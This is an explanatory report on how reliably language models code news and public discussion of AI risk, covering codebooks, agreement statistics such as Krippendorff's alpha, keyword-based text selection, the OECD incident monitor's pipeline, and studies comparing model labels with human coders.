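# How reliable are language models as coders of public discourse about AI risk?

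## What coding text means and how its reliability is measured

In content analysis, researchers sort texts into categories under written rules so that they can count what a large body of text contains. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, quoted in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), describes its goal as making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them. Scholars have long applied the method to newspaper editorials, speeches and party manifestos, and some now apply it to public discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know, for example, what share of news articles discuss existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and whether that share is growing.

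People used to do the sorting, but large language models increasingly do it. A large language model is a program, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Labeling a hundred thousand articles with a model can cost less than paying a team of students to label a few thousand. Whether the resulting percentages mean anything depends on steps that long predate language models.

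### From a concept to a percentage

A project begins with a concept, and everyday concepts are loose. For example, an article might mention extinction only once, in a quotation, or its writer might worry about humans losing control of AI but never mention deaths. The researcher writes a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for deciding whether such articles count as discussing existential risk. A coder, who may be a person or a model, then applies the codebook to assign each text to a category. This is called coding, or annotation. Researchers use the results to estimate prevalence, the share of texts that truly belong to a category. For each country in its sample, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) does this by dividing the number of articles reporting a given AI risk by the number of all articles from that country.

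A good codebook entry is longer than most people expect. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) give each category an exact label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what does not, and examples of both. Their version of a codebook on political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single crowd that turns violent. A clarification excludes clashes with a state force, so a mob that attacks police during a raid counts as a "violent political demonstration" instead. Without that clarification, two sensible readers could easily code the same attack differently.

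Another project could define the same category differently and be just as correct. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith compare four established codebooks for protest events. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another sets no minimum and includes such violence. The correct label for a sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore depends on the codebook, and so does the published number of protests, even when every sentence is coded correctly.

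Codebooks on AI risk also need to distinguish a text's topic from its stance, the position it takes on a claim. A columnist who ridicules talk of extinction is writing about existential risk but rejecting it, perhaps in a cheerful tone. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people coded news sentences about danger by the role each sentence gave AI: a source of danger, neutral, or positive in countering harm. Existential risk was a subcategory of "source of danger".

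### How a language model does the coding

The researcher puts the codebook and one article into a prompt, the written input to the model, and asks for a label. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain what happens next by comparison with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model turns the whole prompt into a long list of numbers, h, which represents patterns in the text. It also holds a list of learned weights, w, for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. The probability of token i is

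P(token i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

where the sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", nearly all the probability should fall on those two words, and the likelier one normally becomes the label. It is the most probable continuation of the prompt, which need not be the correct answer.

The label still has to be extracted from the model's output. In one test for *Codebook LLMs*, the prompt contained a news story about a schoolboys' demonstration that ended in scuffles and firing. The model returned the label for a violent political demonstration, followed by a paragraph of justification. A short program then compared the start of the output with the list of permitted labels and recorded the match.

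Researchers call this zero-shot coding when the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples, and few-shot coding when it includes a handful. Older automated methods include dictionaries and trained classifiers. A dictionary method counts words from a list. If the list includes "extinction", it flags an article about AI tools for counting frogs at risk of extinction, but misses one whose author fears that machines "could finish us off". A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already coded, often thousands of them. Adding a category requires people to code more texts by hand, whereas with a language model, researchers only need to write a new paragraph of instructions.

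Human coders ask questions, such as whether labour strikes count or how many people make a protest, and the researcher's answers improve the codebook. A model will instead produce plausible labels from the bare word "protest", a problem that Halterman and Keith call silent failure. It appears to be common. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals and found that in 29 of the tasks the researchers had named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Supplying the full codebook helps only if the model follows it, and Halterman and Keith warn that a model may instead apply the general notion of "protest" that it acquired in training.

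Some projects let the coder record uncertainty. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used Claude to code the positions of interviewed researchers. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time, with a structured prompt that allowed "unsure" as an answer. Without that option, the model has to assign a definite position to an unclear passage.

### Reliability, validity and the human reference

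Reliability means that the coding can be repeated with the same result. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability (one coder gives the same labels on a second pass), replicability (different coders, working separately from the same instructions, give the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Trusted standards rarely exist, so replicability is the usual test. The coders must not confer, because settling doubtful cases by discussion raises agreement without showing how much agreement the written instructions alone would produce. If a language model returns identical labels on two runs, that shows stability, the weakest of the three.

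Validity means that the labels capture the intended concept. A word count is repeatable but may still measure the wrong thing, and coders can agree because they share an error. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couples later exchanged contact details. Both the model and the humans had treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Because this was a single study, and of prediction, it shows that shared error is possible but not how common it is. In research on AI risk, a model and a human coder could make a similar shared error if both answered yes whenever an article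 mentioned the Terminator.

Researchers can look for such errors by testing the coder on near misses, such as gloomy articles about AI and jobs that never mention extinction, or by checking whether the labels relate to outside events as theory predicts. Few researchers do much of this. Most of the tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed relied on comparing the labels with an existing set, usually one made by humans. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 used only one kind of evidence. Another 8 tasks had no validation.

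The human labels in such a comparison are reference labels, which are used to score the model but may themselves be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a person differ, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both readings. For *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), for example, two researchers coded reports of AI incidents. They agreed almost perfectly on most variables but poorly on one category, AI in recruitment, because one of them included dismissals decided by AI in that category and the other put them under AI supervision of workers. The published results follow the first author's coding. A model that read the category as the second coder did would have scored badly against those results, for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

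### Two coders, 100 articles

Suppose two coders separately read the same 100 news articles and record whether each discusses existential risk from AI. Both answer yes for 3 articles and no for 91, and they disagree on 6.

Raw agreement is the share of texts with matching labels, here (3 + 91) / 100, or 94%. Agreement can be this high even if one coder never reads the texts. Suppose the disagreements split evenly, so that each coder answered yes six times. If coder B were replaced with someone who answers no to every text, agreement with coder A would still be 94%.

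Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The two coders produced 200 labels, of which 12 were yes (two for each of the 3 shared articles and one for each of the 6 disputed ones) and 188 were no. Draw two of those labels at random, and the chance that they differ is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199), or 11.3%. The coders differed on 6% of articles. In the short form that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives for two coders and two categories,

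α = 1 − (199 × 6) / (188 × 12) = 0.47

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so these coders had a little over half the disagreement expected by chance. The coder who never opens an article scores −0.03, which is about chance level.

By common convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) stress that what matters is whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable, not whether agreement is better than chance. They also recommend reporting an interval around alpha. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how competitive an election challenger seemed, and alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

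The same number of disagreements lowers alpha more when a category is rare. Had the two coders agreed on 47 yeses and 47 noes, their six disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.88 instead of 0.47. In four of the 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues recoded, under 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though raw agreement was above 85%. Alpha is also unstable in small samples. If one of the six disagreements had been a shared yes, alpha would have risen from 0.47 to 0.59.

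Some statisticians therefore prefer coefficients that derive chance agreement from the number of categories. With two categories, chance agreement is 50%, so the coefficient for the example is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.88. Hayes and Krippendorff reject this approach because rarely used categories inflate the result. Their objection looks right for anyone tracking existential risk, since the 0.88 comes mostly from the 91 articles about other topics.

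Alpha treats the coders as interchangeable, so researchers scoring a model against reference labels need measures that show the direction of the errors. Here, coder A supplies the reference labels and coder B is the model.

- Precision is the share of the model's yeses that the reference confirms.
- Recall is the share of the reference's yeses that the model finds.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the reference's noes that the model marks yes.
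- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, here yes and no.

If the six disagreements split evenly, the model answers yes six times and is right three times, so its precision is 0.50. It finds three of the six yeses in the reference, so its recall is also 0.50, as is its F1. The table compares this with a case in which all six disagreements are articles that only the model marked yes.

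| Measure | Disagreements split 3 and 3 | All 6 are extra yeses from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Alpha | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share of articles marked yes, reference | 6% | 3% |
| Share of articles marked yes, model | 6% | 9% |

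Agreement, alpha, F1 and macro-F1 are identical in the two columns, but the share of articles the model labels yes matches the reference only on the left, where its errors cancel. On the right, the share is three times too high. Anyone who plans to publish a share therefore needs to see precision and recall separately. Macro-F1 also makes the model look better than it is here, because it averages 0.50 for yes with 0.97 for no, which is easier to get right. When only 6 articles in 100 belong to the category, a false-positive rate of 3.2% is enough to make half of the model's yeses wrong.

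### The steps of a tracker

A tracker repeats this kind of measurement over time and reports the shares or counts as a trend. Building one takes seven steps, and each can fail in a different way.

1. Collect the texts, usually with a keyword search in a news archive or on a platform. Articles that discuss the risk in other words never enter the count.
2. Write the codebook. If it leaves borderline cases open, each coder settles them privately.
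3. Choose a model and write the prompt. Another reasonable choice might have given different labels, and readers see only the one that the researcher kept.
4. Have people code a validation sample, texts drawn at random with known probabilities, to measure the model's error. A small sample may contain almost no cases of a rare category; Desai and colleagues found one comparison that rested on 50 of 68,000 posts.
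5. Run the model on every text and extract the labels. If it refuses some texts and the researcher drops them, the remainder may no longer represent the whole.
6. Compute the shares and adjust them for the measured error. An adjustment based on faulty reference labels carries their faults into the result.
7. Repeat the measurement and publish the trend. A new model version, or a change in how people write about AI, can move the line when opinion has not moved.

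## Finding the texts about AI risk

Before a model codes any texts, a researcher chooses newspapers or websites, searches them for certain words and removes apparent duplicates. Any of these choices can cause selection error, in which the collected texts differ from the ones the researcher wants to describe. Suppose a tracker reports that 5% of articles on AI discuss extinction, but its archive holds only business newspapers. Even if every article was coded correctly, that figure might not hold for the press as a whole. Comparing the model with human coders would not reveal the problem, because the humans would read articles from the same archive.

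### Sources and paywalls

News covers some kinds of AI risk far more readily than others. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell others, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car passes these filters easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may do harm for years without any news coverage.

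Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, warns that trackers built on news may over-represent entertainment because reporters gave the Hollywood strikes so much attention. That is not necessarily an error for someone studying public discussion. If newspapers write more about actors than about warehouse workers, a tracker of newspapers should show it. But readers would be wrong to treat the result as a measure of who is at risk or of what the public thinks.

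The effect of paywalls is harder to spot in the finished figures. A collector without a subscription may receive only a headline and a few opening lines. Shen (2026) had the full text of the Wall Street Journal for *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, including an article titled "The Best Ways to Ask ChatGPT Questions". The title sounds like a how-to guide, but the body explains that some ways of prompting make biased or incorrect answers more likely. A coder with only the headline would reasonably have coded the article as unrelated to risk. Leaving out paywalled outlets doesn't solve the problem, because subscription newspapers have different readers from free sites and probably cover AI differently.

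### Searching for words

Most researchers select texts from an archive by keyword, and a narrow keyword misses many relevant ones. Ledford searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for incidents that affected workers. The keyword "scheduling" retrieved 6 incidents, all of them relevant, while "compensation" retrieved 33, of which 11 were relevant. Seven search terms together found 57 relevant incidents, and more terms might have found others. A search for "scheduling" alone would therefore have missed at least 51.

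Longer lists of search terms do better. To build a dataset of AI incidents in the news, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100 AI terms to filter 674 million articles from one web archive down to 2.3 million. The same filter found 96% of 9,561 articles from two existing incident databases. That figure probably overstates how well the filter works, because somebody had already recognised those articles as stories about AI, and such stories tend to use the obvious words. The test would not have included an essay that refers to AI only as "machines that no longer need us".

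Shen's search shows the opposite problem, that an article can contain the search words without being about AI risk. An article qualified if it contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 forms of words such as "risk", "threat", "fear" and "doubt". Shen counted "AI" only in capitals, to avoid the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai", and left out "LLM" because it can also mean a Master of Laws degree. Of 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025, 7,787 (2%) qualified.

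One of the articles was about Harvard's endowment. It discussed government threats to university funding and mentioned AI only in passing, in connection with work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To find out how often articles mentioned AI alongside unrelated threats, Shen used a statistical method that groups words by how often they occur together. It produced 18 topics, and Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each. An article passed if its title clearly named a harm or risk from AI. Otherwise Shen read the full text, and the article passed only if at least one complete paragraph explained how developing or using AI creates or increases an actual or potential harm. For example, a report on the Hollywood actors' strike passed because one paragraph described studios using AI to replace writers and copy performers' likenesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol applied the same rule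 separately, and Shen reviewed the disagreements and made the final decisions.

Only 165 of the 360 articles (46%) passed. In the topic centred on chatbots and research, 18 of 20 articles passed, while none did in the topic on analysts' market forecasts. Because Shen picked typical articles rather than random ones, 46% is not an estimate for all 7,787. It is still low enough to show that matching two word lists does not reliably identify articles about AI risk.

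Shen then dropped the four topics with fewer than five passing articles, a fairly lenient threshold. In the 14 remaining topics, 122 of the 280 reviewed articles had failed. One of these topics, about schools, universities and tariffs, was kept even though only 5 of its 20 reviewed articles had passed. An automatic comparison with a standard list of AI risks then assigned the whole topic to "malicious actors and misuse".

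Coincidences of this kind can also distort a trend. The share of Journal articles that matched both lists rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Much of that rise may reflect genuine concern, but as more ordinary business stories mention AI, more of those stories will also happen to contain "risk" or "fear". Shen's review did not compare years, so it cannot show how much of the rise is due to coincidence.

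### The OECD's monitor, step by step

A person can check 360 articles by hand, but not the world's daily news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, uses language models for that job in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor tracks events, under two definitions:

- An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or legally protected labour and intellectual property rights, or to communities, property or the environment.
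- An AI hazard is a similar event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

Much of the discussion of AI risk doesn't report a concrete incident. For example, a column arguing that superintelligent AI might kill everyone describes no harm and, on most readings, no event. Zhang and colleagues had people label 2,000 AI news articles, of which 193 reported a concrete incident, 407 discussed risk without one, and 1,400 had nothing to do with risk. A collection restricted to concrete incidents would therefore miss about two-thirds of the articles on AI risk. The monitor may be a good source on reported harms, but it is a poor one for measuring how often people discuss extinction.

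OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process, which runs daily:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service, groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event, and tags the cluster with concepts. The OECD retrieves the events with AI tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
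2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, receives a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify the individual articles, this time from their text, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o called an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, the event is dropped.
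4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, generates a title, a summary and details such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. Software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and picks out the ten most similar. The o3-mini model judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

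Step 2 is the most likely to lose a relevant event permanently. If Event Registry's summary leaves out the part about AI doing harm, the small model may reject the event before any model has received the articles, and no later step recovers it.

In early December 2026 the OECD's page still named these three models, which date from 2024 and January 2025. Either the monitor runs on models several generations old or the OECD has not updated its description. The page's summary table lists around 10 incidents or hazards a day, drawn from about 1,000 AI events, but a note below the table gives an average of 30 a day. The intake is also uncertain. According to the methodology page, Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, but at the monitor's launch the OECD gave the figure as more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources.

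The methodology page gives no error rates for the current process, but the OECD published some for the classifier it replaced in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% for that classifier, on a test set of 245 incidents and 94 similar-looking non-incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers, but that tracker classifies incidents from an existing database rather than finding them in the news.

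### When 10 events in 1,000 qualify

Nearly three-quarters of the items in the OECD's old test set were incidents, but in the daily news the share is closer to one event in a hundred. When incidents are that rare, even a low error rate can mean that many of the events flagged as incidents are false positives.

If 10 of 1,000 AI events are truly incidents or hazards, a filter with 90% recall finds 9 of them. With a 2% false-positive rate, it also wrongly flags about 20 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 29 flagged events are correct, so the filter's precision is about 31%. Its count is almost three times the true number. The table applies the same filter to other proportions of incidents and hazards.

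| Truly qualifying, out of 1,000 | Found | Wrongly admitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 27 | 19 | 58% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

Precision measured on one mix of texts is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. On Zhang and colleagues' 2,000 human-labelled articles, the model identified concrete incidents with 90% precision and 76% recall. About one article in ten reported an incident, so these figures imply a very good false-positive rate of about 0.9%. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same in a set where only one article in a hundred reported an incident, precision would fall to a little under half.

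The OECD runs a second model over the flagged events, which can help a lot. If the second model has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would keep about 8 real events and fewer than one false one out of the 29. Precision would rise to about 95%, but recall would fall to 81%. Independence is probably too optimistic an assumption, because both models come from one company and work from the same summaries and definitions. If the second model wrongly accepted half of the first one's 20 false alarms, precision would be only about 45%. The OECD could measure the actual precision by having people check a sample of entries, and publish the result.

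Checking the entries would not reveal what the filter missed. In the example, the one lost event is among 971 rejected ones, and someone might read several hundred of those before finding it.

False alarms also grow with the volume of news. If the number of AI events doubled to 2,000 while the number that qualify stayed at 10, the single filter would flag about 49 events instead of 29. The count would rise by 70% with no increase in incidents, and the share of events flagged would barely change. The OECD (2026) reports a rising count and a stable share for its own monitor. Real incidents growing in step with AI news would produce this pattern, but so would false alarms at a constant rate per event.

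### One story, many entries

A single incident can generate hundreds of articles over several years, including the first report, coverage of the lawsuit and verdict, and features about a worrying pattern. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

Mengesha and colleagues saw the effect when they looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They downloaded the monitor's US entries on chatbots and generated content that involved death, injury or psychological harm, and used a language model to find the matches. It found 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern rather than one event), one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. These numbers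 are too small to establish a trend, but they show that the original count of 77 was a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cleaned the whole monitor in a similar way. They used Claude models to check whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it, then merged duplicates, including any that appeared in two other databases. This left 6,129 incidents as of September 2026. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 entries in the monitor under "incident" alone. Some of the missing entries were genuine incidents that the other databases also contained, so the gap is not an error rate. Still, a researcher who used the monitor's raw count would report at least 50% more incidents than one who used the cleaned set.

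Merging can also go too far. Zhang and colleagues first grouped reports A, B and C together if A matched B and B matched C. A few wrong matches were enough to chain unrelated stories together, and one cluster grew to more than 260,000 reports. They switched to a stricter rule, under which a report joins a cluster only if it matches every report already there. On a test set of 351 known incidents, this rule produced 476 clusters, an overcount of 36%.

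Whether to merge articles about the same story depends on what the tracker is for. Counting harms requires one entry per incident. For measuring public discussion, it may be better to count every article, since a story in fifty newspapers reaches more people than a story in one. A single lawsuit can then dominate a month's figures, so it helps to publish the number of distinct stories alongside the number of articles.

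## How often models agree with human coders

In published studies, agreement between language models and human coders ranges from near-perfect to not far above chance. Much of this variation comes from what each study counted as the correct label and whose coding the model was compared with.

### The early results

In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, code 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing. They measured accuracy against the labels of trained research assistants. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's accuracy in that study was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the crowd workers were a weak comparison,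 since they agreed with one another only 56% of the time. Even the trained assistants agreed only 79% of the time.

Later studies compared models with more skilled human coders. *Large language models as a substitute for human experts in annotating political text* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2025) compared GPT-4 with expert coding of tweets and news articles on four variables. Haman (2026) reviews this literature in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* and describes GPT-4 as highly accurate in that study, judged against the experts' labels.

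Törnberg (2024), in *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, used a firmer standard of correctness. GPT-4 had to name a politician's party from a single tweet, and party membership is a matter of public record. It was right on 93% of American tweets, against 86% for the majority vote of expert coders. But guessing a party is a different skill from applying a codebook, because the model may use any clue in the tweet, whereas someone coding articles about AI risk has to ignore whatever the codebook rules out.

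Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, object that the early studies covered few tasks and relied on public datasets, which were probably in the models' training data. A model trained on the answers will appear more accurate than it would on new text. They tested 27 tasks from password-protected datasets.

### The same instructions for people and models

None of this shows how well a second group of people would have done with the same instructions. Nakamura and colleagues designed their study of 14 political science articles to find out. Thirteen of the articles came from three leading journals. They included the other, on whether governments describe climate change as a security threat, because the concept is rare and hard to define, so models might code it poorly.

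The researchers took one yes-or-no category and 100 randomly drawn texts from each article. Few original codebooks were available, so they wrote new ones from the articles' descriptions, with help from GPT-5.5. Thirteen models coded the texts, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, coded the same texts separately and did not discuss the difficult ones.

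They often disagreed. The table gives the agreement among the three people on half of the tasks.

| What the coders looked for | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an opponent in campaign messages | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Moral rhetoric in party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70% |
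| Emotive rhetoric in parliament | −0.02 | 53% |

Only the top three tasks in the table reached 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. None of the seven tasks missing from the table reached it.

The models agreed with the human coders about as well as the human coders agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where human alpha was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven tasks, human alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

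It may seem odd that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, but this happens whenever the model makes fewer random mistakes. Take a set of texts of which half belong to a category. Each person labels 80% of them correctly, a model labels 95% correctly, and all the mistakes are independent. Two people will agree on

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of texts,

while the model and a person will agree on

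0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%.

Agreement, measured by alpha, is about 0.36 between people and about 0.54 between the model and a person. The higher figure doesn't prove that the model is more accurate, because a model would also score well by reproducing a mistake that most people share.

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States. Each received one task's codebook and 20 texts, ten easy ones on which the models had agreed most and ten hard ones on which they had agreed least. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the three coders less than the models did. In two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues also had specialists code the 20 texts. On the easy ones, the models matched the specialists about 90% of the time and the crowd workers only 68%. Beating crowd workers, as ChatGPT did in 2023, is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace careful coders.

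### Texts that divide everyone

A model and a person might have the same overall agreement rate but disagree with other coders on different texts. To check, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three human coders and classed each text as clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model with the coder they had set aside, and repeated this for all three coders.

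On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third human coder on 89% of the clear texts but only 66% of the ambiguous ones. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. When the first two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third coder's answer creates a two-to-one majority. On ambiguous texts, the models therefore sided with the human majority about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

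The models also disagreed with one another over the same texts. If p is the share of the 13 models that answer yes, their disagreement on a text is

2p(1 − p)

which is 0 when they are unanimous and close to 0.5 when they split down the middle. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where all three people agreed and about 0.25 where they did not. For comparison, a split of eleven models against two gives 0.26.

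Even specialists with doctorates who worked on the subjects in question disagreed more often on the texts that divided the models. They agreed with one another 60% of the time on those texts, compared with 93% on texts that were easy for the models. These figures come from only five specialists and 40 texts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the codebook. This is plausible for a lot of writing about AI. An article might quote an executive's warning that advanced AI "could go very badly for humanity" and then discuss the company's earnings. The codebook may not contain rules for deciding whether that counts as discussing existential risk.

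Coders can disagree about a text because it is difficult, even if it has a correct answer. For example, a deadpan satirical column welcoming our replacement by machines might fool half of its readers, human or model, but those readers would still be wrong. Someone therefore has to read the texts that coders disagree on and decide whether each has a correct answer.

### Rewriting the codebook

To test whether vague instructions were causing disagreement, Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for one of their worst tasks, which asked whether a text from a study of international crises concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. The three people and the 13 models then coded the same 100 texts again.

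With the longer instructions, alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they could not handle so many rules.

Some of the human coders' improvement may have come from practice, since they had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. But the models carried nothing over from the first round, so their improvement must have come from the instructions. This is fairly good evidence that rewriting a codebook can help, though it comes from only one task.

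Coders can agree perfectly on a rule that misses the concept, so revisions to a codebook should aim for more than agreement. For that reason, Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing every unclear text into one category. When ambiguity remains, they propose publishing a range instead of a single share.

### What it means to match the human coders

The three human coders also wrote the study, so they knew what they hoped to find, and they were not specialists in most of the subjects. They skipped the task training, pilot round and discussion of disagreements that are normal in content analysis, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. This made the comparison fair, but it also made the human benchmark easier to reach. If a trained team had reached an alpha of 0.80, models scoring around 0.60 would have looked clearly worse.

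To check the benchmark, Nakamura and colleagues compared their own labels with those of the original coders for three of the 14 studies. They disagreed with the original coders no more than they disagreed with each other. They also repeated the exercise on three more datasets with detailed codebooks by other researchers.

- In one, the original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with each other. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.44 with them.
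- In another, on nostalgia in party politics, the original coders' alpha was 0.56. GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 with them and Gemma 3-27B scored 0.57.
- In the dataset on political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith used, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels. The three doctoral students managed only 0.46.

These results make it less likely that the main finding depends on who happened to do the coding. However, while the best models matched the human coders, weaker ones did not always do so. Pangakis and Wolken's concern about training data also applies, because the datasets are published.

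The more serious problem is that matching human coders is weak evidence of validity when the coders themselves are unreliable. On emotive rhetoric, the three coders had an alpha of −0.02, so a program that answered at random would have agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That would not show that either the program or the coders can detect emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues treat agreement similar to that between human coders as one piece of evidence for validity, which seems reasonable for a task like detecting campaign attacks. For the tasks at the bottom of the table, neither the coders nor the models seem reliable enough to produce a published figure.

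Similar alphas can also hide a one-sided error, as in the earlier example of two coders and 100 articles. If human coders label half of the borderline articles as existential risk and a model labels nearly all of them that way, the model's disagreements will fall on the texts that divide people, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but the model will still apply the label more often than the human coders do.

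### Why another study found low agreement

A year earlier, Eddie Yang and three colleagues had also recoded 14 published political science studies, using 15 models, and reached a much less favorable conclusion. Yang (2025), announcing the paper online, called the models' agreement with the original labels "pretty low" and their agreement with one another only moderate. A third party's reading notes, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, give an alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 for agreement with the original labels and 0.16 to 0.69 for agreement among the models.

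The main difference is what the models had to match. In Yang's study, they had to reproduce existing labels, some by human coders and some by supervised models, the trained classifiers that researchers used before language models. Where a classifier had made a mistake, a language model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. Even careful human coders make mistakes, which also lower measured agreement. In the example above, a model that was right 95% of the time had an alpha of only 0.54 with a person who was right 80% of the time.

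The original coders may also have had information that was not in the prompt. A research team usually trains its coders, answers their questions and settles hard cases in meetings, and little of this appears in the published article. Yang and colleagues collected some new human labels as a robustness check, but according to Nakamura and colleagues, those coders first worked through 20 texts together and reconciled their differences, which also gave them information the models did not have.

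An alpha of 0.41 is also only slightly below the human average, which is about 0.45 across all 14 of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks. The comparison is rough because the two projects did not use the same set of texts, but an alpha of 0.12 is poor even by this standard.

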